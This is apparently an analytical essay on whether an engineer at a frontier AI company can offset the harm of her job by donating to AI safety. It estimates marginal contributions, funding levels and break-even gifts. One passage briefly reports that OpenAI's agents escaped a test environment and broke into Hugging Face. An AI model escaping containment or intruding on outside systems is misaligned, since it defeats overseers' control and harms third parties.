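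One argument is that people worried about AI should take jobs like hers anyway. In the comments on Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, one reader suggested that capability jobs might even be more useful than safety jobs. Capability staff may see developments that a company does not show its safety team, and colleagues may listen more closely to a frightened engineer than to a safety researcher. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours likewise tells frontier staff that they have rare influence which may soon disappear, and reports that OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities won clarifications and commitments. It is more cautious about taking such jobs, and says that influence over a company's culture can be a bonus but probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

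Remmelt Ellen's post argues that even safety researchers do harm at these companies. It gives four reasons:

- Researchers cannot invent ways to contain AI systems as fast as their colleagues make the systems more complex.
- Safety techniques help to turn models into products, and research on dangerous abilities can give other people ideas for building them.
- Competition changes the work, because managers can move a safety researcher to something else and dismiss anyone who refuses.
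- A visible safety team helps the company to recruit idealists and reassure politicians.

A reader asked why it would be worse for a safety-minded person to hold the job than for someone else to hold it. Ellen answered that looking at one person's decision at a time misses what a community could do by refusing together, and that if safety groups stopped recommending these jobs, more people might see the work as something to restrict. 80,000 Hours disagreed and replied that even a job outside safety at one of these companies could be the best step for some of its readers.

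The second and fourth of Ellen's reasons seem the strongest, because they apply even to a researcher who does excellent work. But they show only that safety research has downsides. A technique that makes a model both safer and more profitable could still reduce the risk overall, and somebody has to test safety methods on the most capable models. Few of these benefits would come from the engineer's job, but the last reason applies to her almost directly, because having someone on the training team who is known to worry about AI risk also reassures outsiders.

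Other critics point to cases where people who cared about safety had real power. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, helped to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. In January 2020, he published a paper on "scaling laws" with Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and others, which showed how predictably language models improve with more data, computing power and size. Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish later helped to found Anthropic. Their critics say that this work showed competitors what to build. The usual defence is that someone else would soon have done the same work. The critics answer that Google had invented the basic design behind these models but did not spend heavily on it until ChatGPT appeared.

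Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic's researchers played "a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities" and gives Amodei's early GPT work as an example. Being worried about AI therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will slow it down. But this history doesn't prove that the founders made the world more dangerous, since nobody knows what less worried people would have done in their place. An ordinary engineer has far less influence than a founder, for good or harm.

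AI could also bring great benefits, and faster progress would bring them sooner. If it leads to cures, more people will die with each year of delay. Carlsmith takes these benefits seriously but does not think they justify the present risk. He thinks even people who cared only about themselves, or only about the near future, would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safer methods. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build AI far more capable than humans is that someone else may build it anyway. Someone who put the risk at one in 10,000 could reasonably disagree, but she would be unlikely to feel the need to make up for her job with a donation.

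The engineer can make an estimate without settling all this. Suppose she thinks her company has a 60% chance of adding to the risk and a 40% chance of reducing it by the same amount. The expected harm of strengthening the company is then a fifth of what it would be if she were certain that the company adds to the risk (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). Her doubt reduces the expected harm she has to make up for, but some remains unless she thinks the good effects, weighted by their probability, are at least as large as the bad ones.

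### Whether researchers matter more than chips

In 2024, 80,000 Hours had the impression that building larger models contributed most to progress. Anthropic's recent figures suggest a larger role for research. Kaplan, now its chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish said on the same day that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, which is fewer than outsiders had assumed. This fits Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which estimated that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year.

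Frontier companies spend heavily on chips, so anyone who divided the harm according to spending would assign a large part of it to hardware. If algorithms matter more than that, the people who improve them may do so too. But researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two combine:

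software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

In this model, 1% more research labour speeds up software progress by about 0.55%, and 1% more computing power for experiments speeds it up by about 0.45%. If a company spends four times as much on computing power for research as on researchers, dividing the credit by spending would give the researchers 20%. Under the model, they get 55%. If the model is right, the company would gain by moving money from chips to staff, and the most likely reason it doesn't is that it can't find enough good people. The 0.55 and 0.45 figures could also be wrong.

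Labour in this model includes work by AI, so human researchers account for only part of the 55%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Tadepalli reports METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration, but argues that the share falls below half after allowing for growth in research computing power. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

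It may not be possible to divide the credit for AI progress between the people who invent methods and the chips that run them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Nearly all of the larger gain could be credited to either the inventor or the chips, because there would be no gain without the method and hardly any without the chips for the larger run. The engineer can avoid this problem by asking how much slower progress would be without her.

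### One engineer's contribution

One rough way to estimate the harm done by one job is to divide the whole industry's harm by the number of people who work in it. If AI companies raise the chance of a catastrophe by ten percentage points and employ 100,000 people, each employee would be responsible for a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours similarly reasoned that because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the research.

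An equal share assigns the same harm to an office manager as to the inventor of a new training method. It also attributes all the harm to staff, although investors and chips contribute too. A more serious mistake is using an average when the engineer needs a marginal figure, the difference that one more person makes. The average compares today's industry with no industry at all, but she is choosing between today's industry and a very slightly slower one. The ten-thousandth engineer may add much less than the tenth did.

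For a better estimate, suppose her company has 1,000 equally productive engineers and researchers, so she adds 0.1% to what they do. That speeds up AI progress by less than 0.1%. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of research, which also depends on computing power. If AI progress speeds up by about a third as much as engineering does, she speeds it up by roughly 0.03%.

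If a third of this reaches the industry as a whole, she speeds up the industry by 0.01%. Over five years, dangerous systems would arrive a little over four hours sooner, before accounting for replaceability. The 1,000 colleagues and the third that reaches the industry are invented figures, and changing either could easily make the answer several times larger or smaller.

Her speciality could make her effect larger than an ordinary researcher's. Suppose she gets 0.2% more useful work out of every chip her company uses for research. In Tadepalli's model, that speeds up software progress by 0.09%, compared with 0.055% from adding one ordinary researcher to a staff of 1,000. The same improvement would also make the final training runs cheaper or larger.

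How far her work spreads depends on how quickly rivals catch up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the computing power needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. The standard earlier estimate was a factor of about 3 a year, but it covered 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training. If rivals catch up quickly, her improvements are more likely to end up helping everyone. But if rivals would soon have found the same improvements themselves, she has brought them forward by only a few months.

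Someone inside a company can replace some of these guesses with facts, such as how much her team's last project saved. Outsiders may soon have better figures too. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish the share of its AI research that AI systems do and how it divides its computing power. For jobs in sales or fundraising, the estimate depends instead on how much extra money a worker brings in and how much of it the company spends on training and research.

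All these figures are averages over possible outcomes. The engineer's estimate has to include the small chance that she will find something that saves months, and that chance grows with her skill.

She also has to decide how much a few hours matter. The adviser who used the NeurIPS figure thought speeding up AI did little harm at the time, because the critical period was still some way off. That is harder to believe in late 2026, when AI already does part of the research on its successors. An hour lost now may be one that safety researchers could have spent studying models very similar to the dangerous ones.

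## What a donation to AI safety achieves

The engineer would be giving to a field whose funding is growing quickly. AI safety groups will receive about three times as much in 2026 as they did in 2025, and Anthropic's staff and founders will be able to give far more from next spring. Earlier donors may have achieved a great deal, but her donation would only add to the money the field already has. Premise 3 therefore depends on marginal value, meaning the good that the next dollar does.

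The good record of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, could mislead a donor about how much a new gift would achieve. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* explains that Redwood depends on donations, mostly from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this kind of group "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". So the early money probably did a lot of good. But Redwood now has a grant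 of more than $70 million over two years, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list of funders that the grant-making platform Manifund keeps up to date. A $150,000 gift from the engineer would raise Redwood's yearly income by less than half a percent.

An AI safety group usually pays for its best ideas first. Suppose its first million dollars does 10 units of good, its second does 5 and its third does 2. The average is almost 6 units per million, but the next million will probably do less than 2. A donor who judged the group by its average would expect her gift to do about three times as much good as it probably would.

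Few people have estimated how much good an extra dollar would do across the whole field. The mid-2026 forum post *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* guesses that another $1 billion for AI safety nonprofits would do about as much good as cutting the chance of an AI takeover by 0.15 percentage points. If the benefit is proportional to the money, $1 million is equivalent to cutting that chance by 1.5 in a million, and the engineer's $150,000 to cutting it by about one in 4.4 million. The post gives no derivation, and someone equally well informed could easily pick a figure ten times higher or lower.

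What a donation achieves also depends on the type of work it funds. In a review of the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens estimated that advocacy (drafting laws, briefing politicians and other work to get governments and companies to adopt safety measures) received less than a tenth as much money as research. He also cited a count based on LinkedIn profiles, which found three times as many governance researchers as advocates. He concluded that an additional dollar does more good in advocacy. Low funding is only weak evidence for this, since donors may avoid a kind of work because it does not succeed, and Dickens acknowledges that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default. But research reduces risk only if somebody acts on it, so the best split is unlikely to be ten to one in favor of research.

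### When other donors give less

The engineer's gift may also change what other donors do. Suppose she gives $150,000 to a research group, and a large funder that had planned to cover the group's whole budget cuts its own grant by $100,000. The group gains only $50,000, and the funder spends the other $100,000 on its next choice. If that is a safety project where money does 80% as much good, her gift does as much good as $130,000 would have done if the funder had not cut its grant. If the funder buys malaria nets instead, her gift still does some good, but it adds only $50,000 to AI safety funding. Coefficient could do either, since about half of the $2 billion it expects to give in 2026 is for global health.

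In late 2024, the usual argument for small donations was that they could pay for work that large funders could not or should not support. Some groups need several funders so that they do not depend on one. Some projects have to start within days, before a large funder can find and check them. The law limits what each person may give to a political candidate, so one billionaire cannot replace a thousand ordinary donors. Large funders also avoid some areas, occasionally for bad reasons. People who work in AI may hear of these opportunities early and be good at judging them.

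Much of this still holds, but large funders have since begun to fill some of the gaps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn set up to finance work on the long-term future, now lets about 40 people approve quick grants. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. Someone with only $5,000 to give also has fewer options than before. Manifund reports that Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, while its private funds are for donors who give more than $100,000. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which outside evaluators advise donors, is looking for people who may give at least $50,000 in a round. The engineer could use either Longview's private funds or Lightcone Commons.

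The argument for having more than one funder has held up better. There are more funds than in 2024, but much of their money comes from the same people. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient's money, and Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round this year. He and Tallinn are both backing Lightcone Commons, so a group that receives grants from all three funds may still depend on just these two donors.

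Even a group that large funders like can be short of money. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, had endorsements from both Coefficient and Longview when it appealed to small donors in *Forethought has room for more funding*. A reader asked why Coefficient would recommend the group to others without filling the gap itself. If a funder holds back so that a group will not depend on it, outside gifts add their full amount to the group's budget. They may add more, because a funder that will pay at most half of a budget can give another dollar for each dollar from someone else. But a funder may also hold back because it thinks the group has enough, so the engineer would have to ask which reason applies.

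### The size of the new fortunes

Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge Pollard values at $112 billion at the listing price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) adds up the other promises: a new company fund that holds 5% of the shares, the shares that staff have pledged, and the company's matching gifts. These come to roughly $136 billion at the same price, bringing the total to about $248 billion. But the founders can legally change their minds, and they have not decided who will get the money or when.

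*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) is the best-known forecast of how much OpenAI and Anthropic wealth could go to charity. In May, it added up three pools of money: $220 billion in the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI), $90 billion from Anthropic's founders and $60 billion from its staff. If the owners spent 10% a year, they would give $37 billion a year. If the companies doubled in value and the owners spent 15%, they would give around $100 billion. Americans now give about $600 billion a year to all causes.

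Anthropic's value has risen by two thirds since Ransohoff wrote, from $900 billion to $1.5 trillion, but her forecast should rise by less. She assumed that the founders owned 13% of the company, whereas the $112 billion figure implies about 9%, so their pledge has grown by only a quarter. The assumption that donors will give away 10% a year may also be much too optimistic. In a debate published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich said that even wealthy people have tended to give away 1% or 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Reich also worries about donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. Berger replied that these accounts pay out about 20% a year on average, and Reich answered that an average can hide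 many accounts that pay out nothing.

Reich's low rate is probably wrong for the OpenAI Foundation, which holds more than half of the $370 billion and is already a charity. It may also be wrong for Anthropic's staff, since people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have little reason to save for the distant future. But it is too early to tell, because most shareholders cannot sell until mid-May 2027, 180 days after the listing, unless the company's first-quarter results allow them to sell sooner. The founders must keep some of their shares for up to a year. By then the shares could be worth far more or far less. They closed at $97.17 on the first day and at $87.64 two trading days later.

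### How much of it is for AI safety

Manifund gives the fullest count of what AI safety receives now.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
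| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |

The forum post that guessed at the next dollar's value puts total giving in 2026 at $1.6 billion. That figure is somewhat too high, because some funders give to each other and Coefficient's billion also covers other catastrophic risks. Of the total, only the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million clearly comes from the new fortunes. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an earlier edition of the same list published in July, noted that the other big funders had been in the field for a long time.

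Much of the new money will go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic's company fund was worth about $74 billion in late November. According to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, the company intends to keep its safety research in-house and use the fund mostly for other kinds of giving, perhaps including help for workers whose jobs AI changes. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give at least $1 billion this year, about four times what Manifund expects it to spend on AI safety. The effective altruists among Anthropic's staff belong to a movement that has also long supported global health and animal welfare.

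*Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* is unusual in guessing what share of Anthropic's value will go to AI safety. It estimates that good AI safety work will get 17% of the founders' holdings, 14% of the staff's, and about 3.5% of outside investors'. Weighted by each group's stake, these shares come to roughly 7% of Anthropic, or about $105 billion at the listing price. The post calls these "quick guesses", but even a tenth of that sum would fund more than five years of giving at the 2026 level.

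*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models yearly funding for AI safety. In its main scenario, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders alone direct $6.84 billion a year to the field from 2028, of which it can use only $0.92 billion well in the first year. But the model starts from $0.22 billion in 2025, less than half of Manifund's count, and the field will already spend more than $0.92 billion in 2026. Either the field can grow faster than Chuzeville assumed, or some of this year's money is buying very little.

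All this weakens the engineer's case for earning to give, because the new money makes each dollar she donates less valuable but doesn't make her job less harmful. By a common rule of thumb, each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good, so one more dollar does half as much good when the budget is twice as large. By that rule, a gift in 2026 does less than a third of the good it would have done in 2025. If the budget reached $6.84 billion in 2028, she would have to give $1.8 million that year to do as much good as $150,000 did in 2025. The rule may be too pessimistic, since better projects appear as a field grows, and work on AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones may be worth more than earlier work was.

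Her gift would keep more of its value if she supported work that the new donors are likely to avoid. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that groups that test models or do alignment research will benefit, and that PauseAI and MIRI, which want to halt development of more powerful systems, probably will not. A reader of the forum post similarly predicted that most money from Anthropic would go to inoffensive research of the kind AI companies already do. If the engineer agrees that the world needs a pause, her $150,000 could still achieve a lot at groups like PauseAI and MIRI, though she would be paying other people to stop the work she does every day.

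### Giving now or later

If money will soon be plentiful, a donor should give soon. Jeff Kaufman, whom 80,000 Hours used as its example of earning to give, now runs a biosecurity project. In December 2025 he was considering giving more than his usual 50%. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), he imagines that he has $200,000 to give, and that other people will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. He could split his money evenly between the two years or give it all now. Once he has given $100,000 this year, the other $100,000 would increase the charity's funding by 9% if he also gave it this year, but by only 1% if he gave it next year. By the rule of thumb about doublings, it would do almost nine times as much good this year.

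Early money can also help a charity prepare to use larger sums well. Kaufman especially favours gifts that do this, because he has found that programmes take time to grow. A safety group might hire a manager and an accountant this winter so that it can take on twenty researchers next autumn. In July, Berger similarly advised donors who already have cash to spend faster, because they could fill the best funding gaps before the new donors arrived and there might be fewer such gaps afterwards.

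Waiting makes sense if the donor's investments grow faster than the field's budget. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* assumes that spending on safety nonprofits will grow 1.6-fold a year and that good investments in AI will double each year. On those figures, a donor gains about 25% a year by waiting, and the post suggests that an extremely skilful investor could do far better. Its readers doubted that anyone could earn such returns for long, or on large sums. In Chuzeville's main scenario, the field's budget would be about 3.7 times as large in 2028 as in 2026, so a donor who waited would need returns of more than 90% a year to keep up.

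According to the same post, large donors will probably also buy computing power for safety research once AI can do most of the work. The post's guess is that money saved for this purpose does between about a quarter and two thirds as much good as money given to nonprofits now. By that estimate, $100,000 given today does as much good as $150,000 to $375,000 set aside for later.

Kaufman acknowledged that he might be wrong because Anthropic could fail, its listing could take years, or its staff could support other causes. The listing has now happened, about seven months earlier than the prediction market he consulted suggested, and most shareholders will be able to sell in less than six months. A donor with savings can give before then, but someone still deciding whether to take a job would have little time to earn money to donate. If the engineer started in January, she would have earned only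 a few months' salary by mid-May. Employers usually hand over equity in instalments over several years, so most of her money would arrive at the same time as everyone else's or later.

### AI shares as a hedge

An employee who fears AI might still want to hold shares in AI companies, because the shares could make her rich when safety work most needs money. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran set out the general idea, which she called mission hedging, in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017). Charitable foundations often sell their shares in firms they object to. Roth Tran argued that a foundation may do better to buy more if a firm's profits rise with the harm it does, because the foundation will then have the most money when there is the most harm to fight.

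Suppose the engineer has $100,000 to invest and then donate, and sees two equally likely futures. In one, AI advances fast and is dangerous, and a dollar for safety does 3 units of good. In the other, AI advances slowly, and a dollar does 1 unit. An ordinary fund leaves her with $100,000 either way. AI shares leave her with $180,000 in the fast future and $20,000 in the slow one, so the average is the same. The expected good is:

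- ordinary fund: ½ × 100,000 × 3 + ½ × 100,000 × 1 = 200,000 units
- AI shares: ½ × 180,000 × 3 + ½ × 20,000 × 1 = 280,000 units

The shares do 40% more good without earning more on average. In general:

expected good = average payoff × average value of a dollar + covariance

The covariance measures how much the payoff and the value of a dollar rise and fall together. In the example it is 80,000, which is the whole difference between the two investments. If shares paid most when a dollar was least valuable, the covariance would be negative and hedging would do harm.

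It may well be negative now. When AI shares soar, other donors who hold them get richer too, and safety groups may have more money than they can use. If a dollar then does only half a unit of good in the fast future, the ordinary fund produces 75,000 units and the AI shares 55,000. The forum post therefore advises safety donors to sell most of their Anthropic shares as soon as they can. TNW describes the opposite risk, that if AI shares crash, the budget for independent checks on AI companies shrinks just as the need for them grows. A donor who held other assets could then help fund those checks.

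There are also practical objections. In the fast future, the engineer might not be able to sell her shares and get the money to researchers in time. Share prices also follow profits, and an AI company can make dangerous systems without making much money. If she thinks Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, she will want the most money in the futures where a rival wins, but those are the futures where Anthropic's shares would give her the least. In October, Coefficient said that it and its main backers would by default give any equity they receive from investing in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that their work on AI policy stays independent.

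Even where hedging is wise, it justifies owning the shares but doesn't justify doing the job, because anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy Anthropic's shares since November. A software engineer at a bank can hedge just as effectively as one who trains models, and she can choose how many shares to hold.

### When money does not buy safety

MacAskill's donor could pay for two charity workers because there were workers to hire. If a safety group already has money for two more researchers but cannot find anyone good enough, another $150,000 may go unspent. If the group is looking for someone like the engineer, she could do more by applying for the job than by donating.

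Funders behave as if people were scarce. In September, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to start new AI safety organisations and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A funder that advertises for founders on that scale probably has more money than good uses for it. Berger also told Smith that government AI safety institutes struggle to keep their staff. But plenty of people want to do the work. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off, had more than 100 applicants in its first round and gave eight of them grants worth $132,000 in all. It may have rejected most applicants because their proposals were weak.

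Donations can reduce the shortage by paying for training or for salaries that compete with those at AI companies, but this takes years. In Chuzeville's main scenario, the field cannot use all its new money until 2033, and someone who expects dangerous systems before then should give little credit to what the money buys afterwards. Spending on computing power might help sooner, since AI systems can now do part of the research. According to the forum post, computing power could absorb tens of billions of dollars, but donors may not always be able to buy it or use it well. A safety group that pays for access to frontier models also passes some of its donations on to the companies that build them.

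Some donations may do harm, since alignment research can also speed up AI. Suppose a project lowers the risk from AI by 10 units but speeds up AI enough to add 4 units back. A donor who counts only the reduction overestimates the net benefit by two thirds. If the project added 12 units instead, her donation would increase the risk. Advocacy can also speed up AI. Dickens thinks much past advocacy backfired because campaigners told people how important AI would be, and some of those people went on to build it. He advises advocates to stress AI's danger rather than its importance.

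Someone who works for an AI company may also be unable to fund independent scrutiny. METR, which tests frontier models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it is usually stricter. The Astralis Foundation, which pools gifts for international work on AI safety, refuses money from employees of the major AI companies. Astralis could consider the engineer's gift if she worked at a bank for less pay, but taking the AI job would rule out some of the places where her donation might have done the most good.

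## Calculating how large the donation must be

To defend premise 3, the engineer has to quantify the harm of her job and the good her money does. She can then calculate the break-even donation, which is the smallest yearly gift whose expected benefit equals the expected harm of the job. If she gives less, the net-benefit claim is false.

### The example of finance

80,000 Hours once did this calculation for a finance worker who earns $200,000 a year and gives away $50,000. A dollar to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, does at least 20 times as much good as a dollar given to a random American. The recipients are about 100 times poorer than Americans, but 80,000 Hours used 20 to be cautious. It thought the Against Malaria Foundation was about four times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, or 80 times as good as giving to a random American. Donating the $50,000 there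 would therefore do as much good as giving $4 million to random Americans, and would save about seven lives a year.

80,000 Hours found a rough estimate that finance workers cost the American economy about 30% of their salary, and it put this harm at about $70,000 a year. It estimated the harm from jobs that make a financial crisis more likely at $42,000. The gift therefore does between 57 and 95 times as much good as the job does harm. The break-even donation is $70,000 ÷ 80, or $875. Even if the worker did both kinds of harm, and both estimates were ten times too low, $14,000 a year would offset the harm.

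These figures describe an average job. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that some bank executives did more harm before the financial crisis than they could have offset by donating. But for the average worker, the good from donating exceeds the harm from the job by so much that large errors in the estimates would not change the conclusion.

Economists can add up what past financial crises cost, and charity evaluators can compare deaths in places with and without malaria nets. The AI engineer has no estimates like these to work from, because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe and forecasters disagree widely about how likely one is. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with excellent records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while experts in the field put it at 3%. Estimates of what safety research achieves are weaker still. One figure in use, a 5% to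 10% cut in the risk for each doubling of research effort, comes from a comment on an internet forum.

She has one advantage over the banker. Her work and her gift both change the chance of the same catastrophe, so she can compare them without deciding how bad it would be. The banker needs a common unit for financial crises and malaria, because his work and his gift affect different people in different ways.

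### Offsetting a chatbot subscription

Dickens relied on this advantage in October 2025, when he estimated how much chatbot users should donate to AI safety nonprofits for each dollar they spend on a subscription. His model has four steps.

1. An extra dollar of revenue raises the company's valuation. A typical start-up was worth 7 times its revenue, and Anthropic had just raised money at 36 times. Dickens took 7 as his middle estimate.
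2. A higher valuation lets the company raise more money and spend it. He assumed that AI companies raise between 5% and 20% of their valuation.
3. The extra spending is a small share of what all frontier companies spend in a year, which he put at $66 billion for 2026.
4. Cancelling the harm of the whole industry would cost some total amount, and the user owes the same small share of it. Dickens thought AI safety groups were spending $30 million to $100 million a year, and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough. That makes $300 million to $10 billion.

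As a formula:

donation per dollar = revenue multiple × share raised × cost of offsetting the industry ÷ industry spending

With a multiple of 7, a share of 10% and an offsetting cost of $3 billion, each dollar spent on a subscription leads to 70 cents of extra spending, and the user owes about 3 cents (7 × 0.1 × 3 ÷ 66). The $66 billion seems to be miscalculated. Dickens started from $63 billion raised by three companies, and assumed that they made up half the industry and that the money would last 18 months. Those assumptions give $84 billion a year, which would lower his answer by about a fifth.

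Dickens gave the model ranges instead of single numbers, so it produces a spread of answers. The median is 6 cents, meaning that the right donation is as likely to be below 6 cents as above it. The mean is much higher, at 87 cents, because the model multiplies its inputs. Several high inputs together can make the answer very large, while several low ones can't push it below zero. For example, a 90% chance that the right donation is 6 cents and a 10% chance that it is $8.16 would give the same median and mean.

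The mean depends heavily on extreme cases. Using the highest value Dickens mentions for every input gives $1.09 (36 × 0.2 × 10 ÷ 66). If no answer were above $1.09 and half were below 6 cents, the mean could be at most 58 cents. Much of the 87-cent mean must therefore come from values outside the ranges he describes.

A donor who gave 6 cents would do enough in half the cases but fall far short in those where the harm is greatest, so she should use the mean when she is uncertain about the harm. When she is uncertain about what money achieves, though, averaging the cost gives too high a figure. Suppose she would need to give either $1,000 or $100,000 to make up for her harm, depending on how well safety work succeeds, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is $50,500. But a gift of $1,980 would do nearly twice the good she needs in the first case and 2% of it in the second, which averages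 to 100%, so her expected benefit would equal her expected harm.

Dickens found it hardest to estimate the cost of offsetting the industry, and his figure for it is mostly a guess about what money achieves. His 87 cents is therefore probably more than a strict break-even donation. One argument against this is that faster AI may do the most harm in the same futures where safety work is expensive. A donor choosing between his two figures should use the higher one, if only because she has a financial interest in the lower one. Dickens rounded the 87 cents up to a dollar for each dollar he spends on Claude and decided to give an extra $240 a year, though he was still undecided about whether offsetting makes sense.

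### What 2026 has changed

Dickens had in mind companies that depend on investors for most of the money they spend. A year later, that no longer describes Anthropic. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion, and it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the loss arose because the company's rising share price forced it to revalue notes it had issued.

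Anthropic can therefore spend an extra dollar of revenue without first using it to attract investment. The fraction of each extra dollar that the company spends, which is at most about one, can replace the revenue multiple and the share raised. In Dickens's middle case their product was 0.7, so the change matters little. Keeping the valuation step would require a much higher multiple than 7. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, the company expected an operating profit of $559 million in the second quarter, at a margin of about 5%. That implies revenue of about $11 billion for the quarter, or $45 billion a year, and the near-trillion-dollar valuation it was then seeking was roughly 22 times that annual figure.

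Dickens's estimate of industry spending is much too low. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Even spread over ten years, that is $80 billion a year for one company, more than Dickens expected the whole industry to spend in 2026. Correcting the estimate lowers the required donation, because each dollar of industry spending is a smaller share of the total.

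The estimate of safety spending was too low by an even larger factor, and correcting it raises the donation. Manifund expects the field to receive $1.85 billion in 2026. If $300 million a year were enough to cancel the industry's harm, donors would already be cancelling it six times over, which hardly anyone in the field believes. Multiplying this year's giving by Dickens's 10 and 100 gives a cost of $18.5 billion to $185 billion. If the industry spends $600 billion a year and each dollar of revenue leads to a dollar of spending, the user then owes between 3 and 31 cents per dollar. Dickens's answer has stayed more accurate than his inputs over the past year, mostly because the errors in them have opposite effects on it.

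### From a subscription to a job

An employee contributes work instead of revenue, so the steps about revenue and valuation drop out. For a job, the formula becomes:

break-even donation = job's share of the industry's harm × fraction that would not happen anyway × yearly cost of offsetting the industry

All the numbers that follow are assumptions, though some have more behind them than others.

- The engineer's company has 5,300 staff, and she does an average share of its harm. Kabir's figures for Anthropic, $1.7 billion a quarter at $107,000 per worker a month, imply a staff of about that size.
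- The company does a quarter of the frontier industry's harm. Her share of the industry's harm is then 1 in 21,200.
- Three tenths of her contribution would not happen without her, slightly less than the third of a job in the earlier example with elasticities.
- Offsetting the industry costs $0.3 billion, $3 billion or $10 billion a year, which are the bottom, a middle value and the top of Dickens's original range.

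| Yearly cost of offsetting the industry | Break-even donation | Share of $550,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | $4,200 | 1% |
| $3 billion | $42,000 | 8% |
| $10 billion | $142,000 | 26% |

She could afford any of these. If her outside offer were $250,000, her surplus pay would be $300,000 a year before tax, and she could give $142,000 and still be better off in the AI job. On these numbers, the net-benefit claim looks easy to defend.

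The next table starts from the middle case of $42,000 and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Middle value | Range | Break-even donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her harm compared with an average employee's | 1 | 0.5 to 5 | $21,000 to $212,000 |
| Company's share of the industry's harm | 25% | 10% to 40% | $17,000 to $68,000 |
| Fraction that would not happen anyway | 0.3 | 0.2 to 1 | $28,000 to $142,000 |
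| Yearly cost of offsetting the industry | $3 billion | $0.3 billion to $185 billion | $4,200 to $2.6 million |

The cost of offsetting the industry affects the result most. It changes the answer by a factor of more than 600, while the other inputs change it by a factor of 4 to 10. It is also the hardest input for her to check. She can find out how large her company is, ask her manager how hard she would be to replace, and measure what her last project saved, but she can't find out what it would cost to cancel the harm of the AI industry.

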